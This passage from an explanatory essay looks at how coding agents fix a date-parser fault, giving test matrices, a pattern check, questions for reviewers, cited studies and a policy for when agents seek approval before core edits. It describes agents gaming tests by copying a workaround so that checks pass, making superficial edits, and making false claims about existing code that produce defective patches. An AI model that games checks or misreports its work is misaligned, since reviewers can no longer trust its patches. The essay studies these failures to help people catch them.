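    assert reminder_due_date("05/03/2026") == date(2026, 3, 5)
```

The swap in the invoice file passes the first test and fails the second. Adding a third module that already contains an old swap makes the tests more informative:

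| State of the program | Invoice | Reminder | Module with an old swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | fails | fails | passes |
| Swap added to the invoice file | passes | fails | passes |
| Parser repaired, old swap left in place | passes | passes | fails |
| Parser repaired, old swap removed | passes | passes | passes |

Only the complete repair passes all three tests. A direct test of the parser would also reject the workaround, but it wouldn't reveal the old swap. Testing this way takes little work when the callers are easy to run, but somebody has to know what each module should produce.

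An agent that sees these tests could still pass them by copying the swap into the reminder file. A check for duplicated rules would catch that. *CodeTaste* uses search patterns that match the structure of code whatever the variables are called, and a similar pattern for the swap would be:

```
$D.replace(month=$D.day, day=$D.month)
```

Here `$D` stands for any date. The check would fail if the pattern matched anywhere in the program, since no module should need the swap once the parser is correct. It would miss a swap written another way, just as the deletion-sensitive tests described earlier miss old code that has been renamed. It is most useful after someone has found the first workaround and knows what to search for.

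General measures of code quality are another option when nobody knows which shortcut to expect. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) found that agents asked to improve code without guidance made plausible but superficial edits. When they received the results of automated quality checks as they worked, their edits were less superficial, but they used several times as many tokens. These checks may still miss a shortcut as small as three extra lines in an invoice file.

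### What should a reviewer ask?

When a patch corrects a wrong date from the parser by changing the invoice file, the reviewer can ask the agent why the parser returns the wrong date and why the agent didn't fix it there. The agent should give a reason the reviewer can check. For example, it may be a good reason that other companies use the parser and expect month-first dates. If the agent claims that only invoices use day-first dates, the reviewer can look at the reminder file and see that reminders use them too.

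Checking such claims seems worthwhile. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined 188 failed runs and found that 127 contained at least one false claim linked to a defect in the patch. In one of these runs, the model assumed a permission check protected all changes to a playlist, but the check covered only changes to the tracks. The patch therefore let users overwrite the details of other people's public playlists. Of the important false claims, 37.9% were about how the existing code worked.

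Reviewers can also look for repairs that a patch left out. Sonwane and colleagues say a typical sign of a partial fix is that the patch corrects one path through the code while an equivalent path elsewhere stays broken. To check the invoice patch for this, a reviewer would need to open at least one other module that reads dates.

It helps to submit a core change as a separate patch. Tian and colleagues cite evidence that patches take more effort to review when they mix restructuring with changes in behaviour. A reviewer can easily check a one-line repair to the parser on its own, but could easily miss it among 300 lines of renamed variables.

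### When should an agent wait for approval?

Encouraging agents to edit core code has an obvious danger, which is that a mistake in the parser can reach all 40 modules. But leaving the parser alone can also do harm. Suppose the workaround corrects the invoices and leaves w other modules with wrong dates. Suppose also that a repair to the parser has a probability q of containing an unnoticed mistake that gives all 40 modules wrong dates. On average, the repair leaves fewer modules wrong if

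40q < w

If the other 39 modules are all wrong now, the repair is better unless it is almost certain to fail (q above 97.5%). If only one other module is wrong, q has to be below 2.5%. The number of dependents makes a core repair riskier, but it can also make it more valuable, and which effect is larger depends on how many dependents the fault already affects. (This treats all modules as equally important and ignores the cost of maintaining the workaround.)

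An agent can't always estimate these numbers, and some mistakes are hard to undo. None of the studies above tested a rule for when agents should seek approval, but the cases suggest that an agent should propose a core change and wait if any of these is true:

- Programs outside the repository may rely on the current behaviour.
- An existing test would need a different expected result.
- Tests don't cover some of the modules that the change would affect.
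- Reverting the patch wouldn't undo the damage, for example because the program would already have sent payments or saved wrong dates.

If none of these applies, the agent could make the change and submit it for ordinary review. The date parser meets the second condition because of the reminder test that expects 3 May. A useful proposal would be short and specific:

> The parser reads 05/03/2026 as 3 May. Forty files use the parser, and three of them swap the day and month back. The attached patch fixes the parser and removes the three swaps. One reminder test expects 3 May. Should it expect 5 March?

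The agent can prepare and test the patch before asking, so the maintainer only has to approve or reject it. If the invoices go out in an hour, the agent can add the swap to the invoice file in the meantime and label it as temporary. The invoice test will fail as soon as somebody repairs the parser without removing the swap.

### Should people keep core code for themselves?

A stricter policy would let agents edit only peripheral files. A project can enforce this through file permissions, which are more reliable than instructions. The main argument for this policy is that people often know things that the repository doesn't record, such as which customers depend on an odd behaviour or what the team plans to replace next month. Another argument, which Ghimire and Damian cite from Konrad and colleagues, is that agents now make architectural decisions that nobody reviews. Agents can also break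 shared code in ways that aren't obvious from the patch. Tian and colleagues describe agents adding an input to a method without accounting for the classes that inherit it, which then no longer match.

A strict ban on changing core code would force agents to write a workaround whenever the fault is in a core module, or to stop and wait for a person to fix it. The Microsoft engineers' experience with suboptimal first fixes suggests that people don't always make such repairs. The ban would also keep agents from tedious core work that they may do well, such as updating all 40 callers of a parser after a maintainer has decided what it should return. When *CodeTaste* gave GPT-5.2 detailed instructions of this kind, its patches met 89% of the rules on average, but 24% of the patches broke the tests.

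That last figure is why the case for letting agents edit core code depends on strong tests. The tests should run several callers, include dates that expose the fault, and come from somebody other than the agent that wrote the patch. With such tests, a project could let agents repair core modules under ordinary review and require approval only in the four situations above. Until it has them, it would be safer requiring approval for all core edits, and it could ask its agents to write the missing tests. Agents should still be able to propose core changes during that time, because otherwise a maintainer may see only a tidy patch to the invoice file and never learn that the parser is wrong.
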